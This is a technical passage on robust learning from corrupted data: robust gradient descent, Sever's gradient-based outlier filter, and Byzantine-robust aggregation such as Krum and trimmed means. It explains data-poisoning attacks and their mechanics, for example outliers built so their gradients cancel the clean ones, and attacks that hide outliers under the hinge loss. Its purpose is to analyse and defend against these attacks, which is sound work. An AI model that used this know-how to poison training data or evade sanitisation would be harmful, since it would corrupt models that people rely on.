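The condition α < τ_ℓ limits ε. In the example above, it becomes √(2ε) < 1, which holds for every ε below one half, but that limit is optimistic. If the constant were 3 instead of 1 and the estimator also had the factor √(log d), the limit on ε for 1,000 parameters would be about 0.8 percent.

Uneven inputs lower it further. If the variance of the inputs ranges from τ_ℓ in one direction to τ_u in another, the scatter of the gradients grows with τ_u, while in the flattest direction the pull towards the solution is only τ_ℓ. Prasad and colleagues obtain the condition

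ε < C τ_ℓ²/(τ_u² log d),

where C is another unspecified constant. The ratio τ_u/τ_ℓ is the condition number, and the tolerable contamination falls with its square. For the idealised estimator with constant 1, the limit is 50 percent at a condition number of 1, 0.5 percent at 10 and 0.005 percent at 100. Inputs in mismatched units can easily have a condition number of 100, since that only takes one input with ten times the standard deviation of another. Rescaling the inputs beforehand helps, but it requires an estimate of their covariance that outliers haven't corrupted.

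Other models avoid this limit because the scatter of their gradients stays bounded as θ moves away from θ*. In logistic regression, the gradient is x times the difference between a predicted probability and a label of 0 or 1, and that difference never exceeds 1 in absolute value. So α is 0, and the method tolerates any ε up to a constant that doesn't depend on the condition number. But the curvature of the logistic risk approaches zero as the parameters grow, so Prasad and colleagues have to restrict θ to a bounded set. Even there, τ_ℓ may be small, which raises the error floor.

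They also argue that above a certain ε the method fails whatever estimator it uses. For regression with noise of standard deviation 1, they place this threshold at a constant times

‖θ⁰ − θ*‖/√(1 + 2‖θ⁰ − θ*‖²).

Above this threshold, the unavoidable error in the gradient at θ⁰ is larger than the gradient itself. A gradient of zero is then compatible with the data, and an adversary can keep the algorithm at θ⁰. This argument isn't quite complete, because the cited lower bound guarantees a large error in the worst case but not an estimate of exactly zero. In the paper's simulations, however, convergence slowed as ε rose, and at high ε the parameters stayed at the starting point.

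### One robust average is not enough

Linear regression can be solved without gradient descent, because the true parameters have the closed form E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[xy]. The plug-in estimator estimates both averages robustly and combines them. With standard Gaussian inputs, E[xxᵀ] is the identity matrix, so only E[xy] remains to be estimated.

However, the largest variance of xy in any direction is 2‖θ*‖² + σ², so the plug-in estimator's error grows with ‖θ*‖. With ‖θ*‖ = 10σ and the earlier idealised estimator, the error can reach 1.4σ at ε = 0.01. Prasad and colleagues point out that, by known lower bounds, no estimator of the mean of xy can avoid this dependence.

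Gradient descent improves on the plug-in estimate by repeating the robust mean estimation. At θ = 0 the gradient of an example is −xy, so a robust gradient step of size 1 from zero gives the plug-in estimate, which is the robust mean of xy. The second step subtracts the current predictions from the labels and estimates the mean of x times the residuals, which is much less scattered than xy. Each later step does the same with smaller residuals, until they are mostly noise.

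Iterating does not help when the gradients have the same spread at every θ. One example is estimating the natural parameters of an exponential family, such as the Gaussian or Poisson distributions. The gradient is a known function of θ minus a statistic of the data point, so changing θ shifts every gradient by the same vector. Prasad and colleagues' bounds for the plug-in estimator and for gradient descent have the same order in this case.

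### Fresh data at every step

The guarantee for mean estimation covers only parameters chosen independently of the data. Under Huber contamination, a fresh batch at each step is independent of the current parameter θᵗ, so the guarantee applies at every step. To make all T estimates succeed with probability 1 − δ, Prasad and colleagues require each to succeed with probability 1 − δ/T.

Splitting the data across steps makes each batch smaller. Five steps on 100,000 examples leave 20,000 for each, which makes the usual sampling error √5, or about 2.2, times as large as with all the data. Running more steps than necessary therefore increases the sampling error, because the extra steps shrink the batches after the parameters have reached the floor. Prasad and colleagues recommend stopping as soon as the term κᵗ‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ falls below the floor. In the example that started at 10σ, this happens after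 three steps.

Under strong contamination, fresh batches do not guarantee that θ¹ is independent of the second batch. An adversary who sees the whole sample can choose the outliers in the first batch according to the clean points in the second, so that θ¹ depends on the second batch before the algorithm uses it. A proof for this adversary has to show that robust estimation works at all parameters simultaneously, or at least at all those the algorithm might visit. According to the University of Washington lecture, it is enough that for every θ some large subset of the data, which may change with θ, has representative gradients at θ.

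Prasad and colleagues regard the splitting as a convenience for the proof and think a more complicated argument could probably remove the need for it. They cite their experiments in support.

### Choosing ε when nobody knows it

The truncation step requires a value for ε. This value can't be set in the usual way, by trying several and keeping the one whose model has the lowest average loss on held-out data, because the held-out data contain outliers too. A robust average of the held-out loss would also require ε.

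Prasad and colleagues instead run a tournament based on Scheffé's estimator, an older method for choosing among probability densities. Each guess for ε produces a fitted model, which assigns a probability density to the data. Each match compares two models, A and B, on the region where A's density is higher than B's. Both models predict what share of the data will fall in that region, and the one whose prediction is closer to the observed share wins the match. The model with the fewest losses wins the tournament.

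Suppose A predicts that 60 percent of the points fall in the region, B predicts 45 percent, and the observed share is 57 percent. A wins because its prediction is closer. Outliers at a rate of 5 percent can move the observed share by at most 5 percentage points, however extreme they are, whereas a single outlier can move an average loss by any amount. In simulations, the winner did about as well as a version of the algorithm that knew the true ε.

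The tournament needs a full probability model of the data, which linear regression with Gaussian noise has but many machine-learning losses lack.

### Experiments

The main simulation was a linear regression with ε = 0.1. Clean inputs were standard Gaussian, every true parameter was 1, and the noise had variance 0.1. The outliers' inputs had standard deviation d in every coordinate, and their labels were all 0.

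This attack badly damages ordinary methods. With unlimited data, least squares converges to the true parameters multiplied by 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1d²). At d = 100 that factor is below 0.001, so the model predicts almost zero for every ordinary input. Huber's loss doesn't help much. It limits the influence of a large residual, but the gradient is the limited residual times x, and x is enormous in the corrupted examples. Prasad and colleagues also tested RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets, and TORRENT, which alternates between fitting a model and keeping the examples with the smallest residuals. TORRENT has strong guarantees when only the labels are corrupt, but this attack also corrupts the inputs.

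The errors of all these methods grew with the dimension. The plug-in estimator's error also grew, as the theory predicts, because the norm of the true parameters was √d. Only robust gradient descent had a steady error, close to 0.1.

The classification test used standard Gaussian inputs, labelled by which side of a plane they fell on. Its outliers came from flipping the labels of one class and greatly increasing the spread of its inputs. Ordinary logistic regression then got nearly every clean test example wrong, and a linear support vector machine got about half of them wrong. The error of robust gradient descent rose gradually with ε. The convergence theorem doesn't strictly cover this test, because a plane separates the clean classes perfectly. The logistic loss therefore keeps falling as the parameters grow, and has no minimum for them to converge to.

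In their third experiment, Prasad and colleagues used 192-by-168-pixel photographs of 38 people. They covered each test photograph with ten randomly placed blocks of 30 by 30 pixels, then tried to reconstruct the original face as a combination of 20 "eigenfaces", which are typical patterns extracted from other photographs. Each photograph is a separate regression problem, in which the pixels are the examples and the weights on the eigenfaces are the 20 parameters.

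| Method | Average reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Best possible with 20 eigenfaces | 0.05 |
| Robust gradient descent | 0.09 |
| Self-scaled regularised robust regression, a method designed for this task | 0.13 |
| TORRENT | 0.175 |
| Least squares | 0.21 |

The blocks cover up to 28 percent of a picture, which is probably far more contamination than the theorem allows. The covered pixels are also contiguous, whereas Huber's model assumes independent draws. The method still came closest to the best possible error, although Prasad and colleagues also show a face that no method reconstructed. The test is easier than the simulations in one respect, because the blocks corrupt only the labels, not the inputs.

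### Why the measured error grew linearly

In the regression simulation, the error grew in proportion to ε, while the theorem's bound grows in proportion to √ε. The bound covers the worst case, so smaller errors are possible, but there are more specific explanations for the difference.

One possible explanation for the linear error is that the outliers were generated the same way at every ε. If outliers at a fixed distance survive truncation, they shift the mean by ε times that distance, so the error grows linearly in ε. An error of order √ε would require outliers at a distance of order 1/√ε, where the tails of these clean gradients are too light to hide them.

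Lai and colleagues' bound weakens to order √ε when the clean variance differs between directions. In this regression, the variance differs only by ‖Δ‖², which vanishes as θ approaches θ*. The √ε term should therefore multiply ‖Δ‖ and belong to α, leaving β of order ε^(3/4), as in the bound for equal variances. If this reasoning is right, the floor is also of order ε^(3/4), apart from the factor √(log d). Doubling ε would then raise the floor by 68 percent, compared with 41 percent for √ε and 100 percent for a linear rate, so the curve is easy to mistake for a straight line over a modest range of ε.

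The sample size may also contribute. Prasad and colleagues used 10d/ε² examples. If they applied this formula at every ε, the ordinary sampling error σ√(d/n) was also proportional to ε. But at ε = 0.1 the sampling error is only about 0.01, so it can't explain much unless the estimator inflates it.

The error at ε = 0.1 does not by itself show whether the error scales with ε or with σ√ε, because the noise had a standard deviation σ of about 0.32, which makes both quantities about 0.1. Prasad and colleagues compare the measured error with ε and conclude that it is near the optimum, but the optimal order for Gaussian data is σε, about 0.03.

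The √ε rate is still the best possible for linear regression when the inputs have only four bounded moments, according to results cited in *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (Ioannou, Pydi and Loh, 2023).

### Heavy tails without an adversary

Extreme gradients can also come from the clean distribution itself, as they often do in financial data. For this case, Prasad and colleagues keep the same descent algorithm but estimate the gradient with the geometric median-of-means, which divides the gradients into blocks, averages each block, and takes the geometric median of the averages. A rare extreme gradient distorts only one block's average, and a minority of distorted averages has little effect on the median. The number of blocks depends only on the failure probability δ the user chooses, and is 17 for δ = 0.01.

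With n gradients of covariance Σ, the error is at most

11√(tr(Σ) log(1.4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. It requires only a finite variance. The plain mean has a comparable guarantee with 1/√δ in place of 11√(log(1.4/δ)). The two are about equal at δ = 0.001, but at one in a million the factor is 1,000 for the mean and about 41 for the median-of-means. Small values of δ matter here because every step of the descent has to succeed.

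Both α and β now shrink to zero as the batches grow, so the error has no floor. In simulations with 128 parameters and heavy-tailed noise, the method had a lower error than least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and two other robust methods. Its advantage shrank as the tails became lighter.

However, the estimator isn't suited to Huber contamination. With 17,000 gradients and ε = 0.01, each of the 17 blocks contains about ten outliers, which can ruin every average. To keep most blocks free of outliers, each block would need fewer than about 1/(2ε) gradients, but the averages of such small blocks vary so much that the error is again of order √(εd).

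### Newton's method and momentum

Each step uses up a batch of data, so an algorithm that needs fewer steps can use larger batches. This matters most when the condition number is large. At a condition number of 100, even exact gradient descent needs about 230 steps to reduce the distance by a factor of 100. Prasad and colleagues suggested studying faster optimisation methods but warned that stability matters more than speed when gradients are inexact.

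Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to correct for uneven curvature. Ioannou and colleagues estimate both the gradient and the Hessian robustly. The Hessian of the risk is the mean of the per-example Hessians, so they flatten each d × d matrix into a vector with d² entries and apply Lai and colleagues' estimator to these vectors. They choose the step size by comparing robust estimates of the loss before and after a trial step. Once the parameters are close enough to the solution, the optimisation error falls like (1/2)^(2ᵗ), where t is the number of steps, until it reaches a floor. The number of steps then grows as log log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε) for gradient descent.

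Since log(1/ε) is already small, the saving is modest for well-conditioned problems, and each step takes much longer. The estimator takes time of order d³ on vectors with d entries. A Hessian has d² entries, so estimating it takes time of order d⁶. With 100 parameters, that is 10¹² operations per step instead of 10⁶, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general bound on the final error is also d times larger than for gradient descent. Ioannou and colleagues remove this factor by assuming that any four coordinates of the inputs are independent.

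Momentum takes much less computation. Nesterov's method adds a multiple of the previous move to each step and evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* analyses this method with gradients estimated by the geometric median-of-means. For risks with curvature bounded away from zero, acceleration reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor, because plain gradient descent already converges exponentially fast. For heavy-tailed linear regression, both methods reach an error of order √(d/n), the best possible.

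The same paper finds a larger gain from acceleration for the Frank–Wolfe method, which keeps the parameters inside a bounded set by moving towards a point in that set at each step. For heavy-tailed regression with n examples and a fixed number of parameters, acceleration cuts the number of steps from about n^(1/3) to about n^(1/5), up to a logarithmic factor, and improves the error from order n^(−1/6) to order n^(−1/5). With a million examples and ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.06, compared with 0.001 for plain gradient descent with robust gradients.

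## Sever: removing outliers after training, then retraining

Gradient descent with a robust estimate at every step spends much of its computation on intermediate parameters that are soon replaced. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for outliers after training has finished. It trains a model in the ordinary way, inspects the per-example gradients at the final parameters, deletes suspicious examples and trains again. Because Sever treats the training procedure as a black box, it can use existing software unchanged.

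### The algorithm

Sever takes n examples, an ordinary training procedure and a bound σ on the standard deviation of the clean gradients in any direction.

1. Train on the current examples (all n at first) and call the resulting parameters θ.
2. Compute every example's gradient at θ, subtract the average gradient, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction in which the gradients vary most.
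4. Give each example a score equal to the squared length of its centred gradient along v.
5. If the average score is at most a constant multiple of σ² (12σ² in the proof), return θ and stop.
6. Otherwise, draw a cutoff uniformly between 0 and the largest score, delete every example that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

(The published pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ, but the proof works only with the average score and σ².)

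Steps 2 to 6 apply the filter for means to gradients. They work well at the end of training because the average gradient is then close to zero, so the outliers' gradients must nearly cancel the inliers' gradients. Suppose 500 outliers have dragged a model trained on 5,000 clean examples to a point where the average clean gradient is g. The outliers' average gradient must be about −10g. The farther the outliers drag the model, the larger their gradients must be in that direction, and the more they raise the variance along it.

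### Why loss, distance and gradient length miss the outliers

Diakonikolas and colleagues compare Sever with simpler filters that also train a model, score the examples and delete some of them, but that use as the score an example's loss, the distance of its input from the mean, or the length of its gradient. They designed an attack on linear regression that defeats all of these simpler filters.

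The attack makes the trained model predict zero for every input. Let X be the matrix of clean inputs and y the list of clean labels. Each of the m outliers gets the input Xᵀy/(αm) and the label −β, where the attacker chooses α and β. With half the squared error as the loss, the clean gradients at θ = 0 sum to −Xᵀy, and the outliers' gradients sum to (β/α)Xᵀy. If α = β, the two sums cancel, and θ = 0 minimises the loss on the combined data. It also minimises the ridge regression loss, which adds a penalty on the size of θ, because the penalty is smallest at zero.

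For example, suppose a training set has 5,000 clean examples with 500-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs, true parameters θ* of length 1 and label noise of standard deviation 0.1. It also has 500 outliers with α = β = 1. If we ignore sampling noise, every outlier has the input 10θ* and the label −1. The table compares the scores after ordinary training reaches θ = 0.

| Score | Each outlier | Clean examples | Clean examples that look more suspicious |
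|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the input from the mean | 10 | About 22 | Nearly all |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 on average | About 32 percent |
| Length of the gradient | 10 | About 18 on average | About 66 percent |
| Sever's squared projection | 100 | About 3 on average | About 0.2 percent |

A filter based on gradient length would delete about 3,300 clean examples before it reached an outlier. The clean gradients are long because they have 500 coordinates, but they point in many different directions. The outliers' gradients all point along θ*, which raises the variance in that direction to about 12, compared with about 1 in every other direction. Sever therefore picks θ* as v, and only about eight clean examples score higher than the outliers.

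Filtering by loss can work well against other attacks. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced TRIM, which repeatedly fits a regression and keeps the examples with the smallest losses. Across every attack, model and dataset the paper tested, TRIM's squared error stayed within 1 percent of the error of a model trained on clean data. But *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that when a filter depends on the poisoned data, poisoned examples can change which examples it accepts.

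### Cost compared with robust gradients at every step

Suppose stochastic gradient descent takes a million steps on a dataset of 100,000 examples, computing one example's gradient per step. Making a robust estimate from the whole dataset at every step would require 100 billion gradients instead of a million. Sever with four rounds of deletion trains five times and checks the gradients after each run, which requires about 5.5 million. The difference is much smaller for full-batch gradient descent, where an ordinary step already uses all the data.

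In the worst case, Sever could retrain n times, because a round may delete only one example. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that in practice it often needs only a constant number of training runs. They also found that when a filter runs repeatedly during training and its deletions are permanent, few of the filter's runs delete anything.

The step-by-step method needs weaker assumptions than Sever, however, because its well-behaved subset of the data can change with θ, whereas Sever needs one subset that is well behaved at every θ. The step-by-step method has also become faster. *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) gives versions for regression that run in time nearly proportional to the size of the dataset, and shows that acceleration works with robust gradients.

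### The guarantee

A γ-approximate critical point is a value of θ from which no small move in a permitted direction lowers the function at a rate greater than γ. If every direction is permitted, this means the gradient has length at most γ.

The theorem assumes strong contamination and a training procedure that always returns a γ-approximate critical point of the average loss on whatever examples it receives. It also assumes that at least (1 − ε)n of the examples are inliers satisfying two conditions at every permitted θ:

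- their gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, and
- their average gradient is within σ√ε of ∇R(θ), the gradient of the population risk.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the population risk. The error does not depend on the dimension.

The conditions have to hold at every θ because Sever reuses the same data in each round, so θ depends on the outliers. This requirement increases the number of samples needed. For smooth losses, the general bound on the sample size is of order dL²/(σ²ε), up to a logarithm, where L is the maximum distance of a clean gradient from the mean gradient. If the gradients have variance of order σ² in every direction, L is at least of order σ√d, so the bound is at least of order d²/ε. With 1,000 parameters and ε = 0.01, d²/ε is 100 million examples.

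The variance bound is also demanding in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have large variance in a few directions and small variance in many. Since σ has to cover the largest variance, the filter tolerates as much excess variance in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

### Why the procedure works

The argument for the filter also applies to gradients. Whenever Sever deletes anything, the outliers account for at least half the total score, so on average it deletes at least as many outliers as inliers.

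With probability at least 9/10, Sever therefore deletes at most 11εn examples in total. The argument requires at least two-thirds of the data to remain, which this bound ensures only for ε up to about 3 percent.

When Sever stops, the remaining gradients have small variance, so by the filter's certificate the remaining outliers can shift their average by only O(σ√ε). The deleted inliers shift it by at most the same order. Since training has reduced the average gradient to at most γ, the clean gradient at θ is at most γ + O(σ√ε). Each round therefore either deletes at least as many outliers as inliers on average or shows that the current model is acceptable.

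### From a small gradient to a low risk

For a convex risk, a small gradient implies a nearly minimal risk. Along the straight line from θ to the best parameters θ*, the slope can only rise, and if it is close to zero at both ends it is close to zero all the way. If every permitted θ has length at most r, the excess risk is

R(θ) − R(θ*) = O((σ√ε + γ)r).

If the curvature is at least ξ in every direction, the slope rises by at least ξ per unit of distance, so θ must be close to θ*. The excess risk is then

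R(θ) − R(θ*) = O((σ²ε + γ²)/ξ).

With σ = 1, γ = 0, ε = 0.01 and constants omitted, the bounds are 0.1r and 0.01/ξ.

In linear regression, no single σ works everywhere because the spread of the gradients grows with the distance from θ*. Diakonikolas and colleagues handle this by running Sever repeatedly in shrinking balls. Each run locates θ* more precisely, so the next can use a smaller ball and a smaller σ. The number of runs is logarithmic, provided ξ is large enough relative to √ε.

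When the inputs have bounded fourth moments and the noise has variance 1, Sever estimates regression parameters with an error of order √ε, but the proof requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples, or 10¹⁴ for d = 100 parameters and ε = 0.01. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), a 2019 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart needs only about d²/ε² examples, or 10⁸ in the same case, and has an error of order σε log(1/ε). That algorithm relies on stronger assumptions about the distribution of the data, whereas Sever is a general method that its designers then applied to regression.

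### Hinge and logistic loss

Support vector machines (SVMs) use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(θ·x)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The slope of this loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so if the inputs have bounded second moments, the same σ works at every θ. But the hinge loss has no curvature to keep θ near a solution, and the best θ may have a very large norm.

Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore restrict θ to length r, which has two costs:

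- The bound for convex risks adds an error of order r√ε.
- Shrinking a longer θ* to length r raises the loss only for inputs within 1/r of the decision boundary, and by at most 2 for each. If inputs do not crowd around any hyperplane, such inputs make up a share of order 1/r.

Choosing r = ε^(−1/4) makes both terms of order ε^(1/4). A similar argument gives ε^(1/4)√log(1/ε) for the logistic loss. Both results hold with about d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

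These rates are weak. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, while a model with θ = 0 has a hinge loss of 1. Ignoring its unknown constant, the logistic bound is about 0.68. This is almost uninformative, because a model that gives every label a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

### Experiments on regression and spam

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm than the one they analysed. In each of a fixed number of rounds, it deletes the highest-scoring examples, which make up a fixed share p of the data. It does not use σ, a random cutoff or a stopping test, and the theorem does not cover it. It also requires an estimate of ε, because they set p from the true number of outliers. They chose the models' regularisation using clean data, which a real user would not have. The adversary only added points, as in Huber contamination.

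The baselines were the filters based on distance, loss and gradient length (with and without centring), training without a defence, and RANSAC. The test error reported for RANSAC was the best among all its fits to random subsets, which favoured it.

The Sever experiments tested ridge regression on a drug-discovery dataset with 3,084 training examples, 1,000 test examples and 410 features. Each filter ran for four rounds and deleted a share ε/2 of the examples in each round, in total about twice as many examples as there were outliers. The classification experiments used an SVM trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, with 5,116 features and 1,035 test emails. For the SVM, the filters scored and deleted examples separately within each class.

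| Task | Outliers added, as a share of clean data | Error without outliers | Sever | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug data, mean squared error | 10 percent | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Enron spam, worst error over all attacks | 1 percent | 3 percent | 7.34 percent | 13.43 to 20.48 percent |

On the drug data, Sever's advantage appeared only above about 5.5 percent outliers, and the best baseline was not far behind even at 10 percent. Under attacks tuned against them, most of the baseline filters did worse than no defence, because they deleted mainly good data and so increased the outliers' share. With few outliers, all the methods did better than ordinary training on the original data, apparently because that data already contained some natural outliers.

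*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the Enron attacks, which were built to evade common anomaly detectors. With 3 percent poisoned data, they raised the error on Enron from 3 to 24 percent. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated 96 variants and included the one that hurt Sever most. This test is much harder than one using random outliers, but easier than one using an attack optimised directly against Sever's score.

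A similar search used synthetic data, on which an SVM had an error of 5.8 percent without outliers. At contamination rates up to 3 percent, the worst of the 56 attacks at each rate raised Sever's error to at most 9.05 percent. The worst attack on filtering by loss raised its error above 30 percent at a contamination rate of only 1.5 percent.

### Outliers that appear only in the third round

With 3 percent outliers on Enron, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53 percent. Diakonikolas and colleagues examined 48 attacks. The error was at most 7 percent for 42 of them but much higher for the other six.

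Those six attacks exploited the hinge loss, which has zero gradient for any example that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. Some outliers shifted the model so that it classified other outliers correctly. Those other outliers then had zero gradients, so no score based on gradients could expose them. After Sever deleted the visible outliers and retrained, the model misclassified many of the hidden ones, which then had large gradients.

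The experiment had used two rounds, and some of these outliers remained after the second. With three rounds and a smaller share deleted in each, the error was at most 7.4 percent for all six attacks. The version of Sever with the proof would not need a preset number of rounds, because it rechecks the variance after every retraining, but the user would have to supply σ.

### Neural networks

The theorem covers nonconvex losses, but it guarantees only an approximate critical point, and a neural network can have critical points with high risk. The filter also still has to store a large gradient matrix. With a million parameters and 60,000 training images, the matrix has 60 billion entries.

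In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested Sever on small models that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. (Kamath is also one of Sever's designers.) Their attack trains a second network to generate poisoned images that look ordinary and keep their original labels. They added 3 percent poisoned images, and each defence in the table deleted 3 percent of the training data.

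| Model | Accuracy lost without a defence (percentage points) | After deleting by loss | After deleting by influence on the model | After Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 2.45 | 2.13 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Sever did best in every row of the table, and Lu and colleagues call it a potentially good defence against their attack. But it prevented only about 24 percent of the damage to logistic regression and 12 percent of the damage to the two networks. Lu and colleagues did not design the attack to evade Sever, and suggest that evading it might require an explicit limit on the top singular value of the gradients.

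*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) presents Gradient Canceling, a stronger attack that works directly with gradients. It starts from the parameters of a deliberately bad model and adjusts poisoned images until their gradients cancel the clean gradient at those parameters. Training on the combined data can then settle at the bad model. With 3 percent poison and no defence, the attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST by 9.55 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for Lu and colleagues' attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reduced a larger network's accuracy by 13.73 points, compared with 5.54.

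In principle, Sever is well suited to detecting such cancellation. To cancel the mean clean gradient g at 3 percent poison, the poisoned gradients must average 33 times its length, which adds about 33‖g‖² to the variance in that direction. Under the threshold used in the proof, Sever would start deleting examples if g were longer than about 0.6σ. An attacker who knew this could look for a bad model where the clean gradient is already small. A convex risk has no such models within a small region, but a neural network may have many.

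### Attacks on a small group

Sever's guarantee concerns the average risk, so it offers little protection to a small group. If a group makes up 0.5 percent of the clean data, misclassifying all of it raises the overall error by at most half a percentage point.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked such groups by adding examples that resemble the group's members but carry the wrong label. They tested Sever on a neural network for face classification, training only its last layer. They chose four heavily damaged groups and attacked each with 0.5, 1 and 2 poisoned examples per group member. They gave Sever the exact number of poisoned examples.

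Sever reduced the damage in 11 of the 12 cases, but by more than half in only five. Its best result against the largest attacks was to cut one group's loss of accuracy from 48 to 17 percentage points. In another case, the loss rose from 12 to 13 points. TRIM was similarly erratic. It eliminated the 48-point loss but increased another group's loss from 24 to 26 points.

These filters can fail when poisoned examples outnumber the real ones within a group. Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a synthetic dataset of three groups of 20 points, adding 30 poisoned points to one group. The model learns the wrong label for that group, so the real points in it have large losses. TRIM deletes those points, which makes the attack worse. Jagielski and colleagues report similar results for Sever.

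They also prove a limit for learners that label each group using only the data from that group. If the data come from k separate groups, some attack with at most n/k added points changes the learned model with probability greater than one half. With 100 groups, that is 1 percent of the data. In their experiments, however, some groups were hard to attack. The theorem does not cover every learner, nor does it cover defences that use human input. For example, a carefully labelled validation set could reveal that a group's accuracy has fallen, but whoever builds it would have to know which groups to include.

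## Distributed training with corrupted workers

Sever and robust gradient descent both assume that one computer holds all the examples. Large training jobs often split the data among many machines, called workers, which a central server coordinates. In each round, the server sends out the current parameters θ, each worker returns a gradient computed on its own data, and the server averages these gradients and takes a step. In federated learning, the workers are phones or hospitals that keep their data private, so the server receives only the vectors they send and cannot inspect the examples. A Byzantine worker is one that may send any vector, because of a hardware fault or because an attacker controls it. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

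Let n be the number of workers and f the number of Byzantine workers, so that ε = f/n. Under plain averaging, a single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector U. With ten workers, it sends 10U minus the sum of the other nine gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that every weighted sum with fixed nonzero weights has the same weakness.

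### Workers instead of examples

Huber's model fits this setting poorly because it makes the number of outliers random, which matters little with 1,000 data points but a lot with ten workers. If each of ten workers were corrupt with probability 0.2, at least half would be corrupt about 3 percent of the time, and no method could then estimate the gradient reliably. Theorems about corrupted workers therefore assume a fixed number f of corrupt workers out of n, with f below n/2.

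The number of workers is also usually far smaller than the number of coordinates in each gradient. Suppose 40 honest workers send gradients with a million coordinates, and the noise has the same variance in every direction. The largest eigenvalue of their sample covariance is then about 25,000 times the true variance, by chance alone. A method that relies on excess variance to detect corruption can therefore miss a substantial shift.

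The adversary is stronger than Huber's too. Blanchard and colleagues let the Byzantine vectors depend on the honest ones, which is adaptive additive contamination if the set of Byzantine workers is fixed. Other researchers let the adversary know all the data and take over different workers in each round, which is closer to strong contamination. In most analyses, however, the same workers are Byzantine throughout training. They can then push in the same direction every round, but the server can also use a worker's history to assess whether it is Byzantine.

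Honest workers may hold different data. If the workers are hospitals, for example, one may treat mostly children and another mostly pensioners, so the honest gradients don't all come from a single clean distribution P. The usual goal is to minimise the average of the honest workers' risks without knowing which workers are honest.

### Krum

Two colluding workers can defeat a server that replaces the average with the received vector whose total squared distance to the others is smallest. Suppose eight honest workers send 0, one Byzantine worker sends 900 and another sends 100, which is the average of all ten numbers. The total squared distance is 820,000 for each 0 and 720,000 for 100, so the server chooses 100.

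Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, ignores distant vectors:

1. For each vector, find the n − f − 2 other vectors closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to these neighbours. The sum is the vector's score.
3. Return the vector with the lowest score.

In the example, each vector has six neighbours. An honest 0 scores 0 and the number 100 scores 60,000, so Krum returns 0.

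The guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, which ensures that every vector has at least one honest neighbour. An honest vector's neighbours exclude f + 1 of the other vectors, at least one of which is honest. Every neighbour, Byzantine or not, is at least as close as that excluded honest vector, so distances between honest vectors bound the honest vector's score. A Byzantine vector can be selected only if its score is at least as low, so it must lie near honest vectors.

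Krum requires little computation when there are few workers, because it uses only the distances between pairs of vectors, which take on the order of n²(d + log n) operations. Finding the tightest group of n − f vectors is more direct, but it would mean checking 848 million groups for n = 40 and f = 10.

However, the guarantee requires very accurate gradients. If an honest gradient has variance σ² in each coordinate, it typically lies a distance of σ√d from the true gradient. For n = 40 and f = 10, the theorem of Blanchard and colleagues requires the true gradient to be about 20 times as long as this distance. Workers can reduce the noise by averaging over batches, but if the noise in one example's gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient, each worker needs a batch of about 41,000 examples. Near a minimum the true gradient shrinks towards zero, so the condition fails for any fixed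 batch size.

Krum also returns only one worker's gradient, so it loses the reduction in noise that averaging would give. Blanchard and colleagues suggest repeating the selection to use more of the honest gradients.

### Medians and trimmed means

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) have the server take either the median or the trimmed mean of the n workers' values in each coordinate of the gradient. Each worker holds s examples from a common distribution, for a total of N = ns, and uses all s of its examples in every round.

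For risks with curvature bounded away from zero, the trimmed mean brings the parameters to within an error of order

ε/√s + 1/√N

of the optimum, leaving aside logarithms and the dependence on d. Yin and colleagues show that no algorithm can achieve a smaller order. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is the error floor, and unlike the floors in earlier sections it shrinks as the honest workers collect more data. A worker's gradient is an average over s examples, so its standard deviation is proportional to 1/√s, and Byzantine workers have to hide within that narrower spread. Adding more workers with the same s and ε doesn't lower the floor.

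The floor is proportional to ε instead of √ε because averages of many examples are nearly Gaussian, even if single gradients are not. The averages are still slightly skewed, which separates their median from their mean and adds a term of order 1/s to the median's error, where s is the number of examples per worker. With 1,000 workers, 10 examples each and ε = 0.1, the three error terms are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.1, so the skew term is the largest. With 100 workers, 10,000 examples each and the same ε, they are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so the skew term hardly matters.

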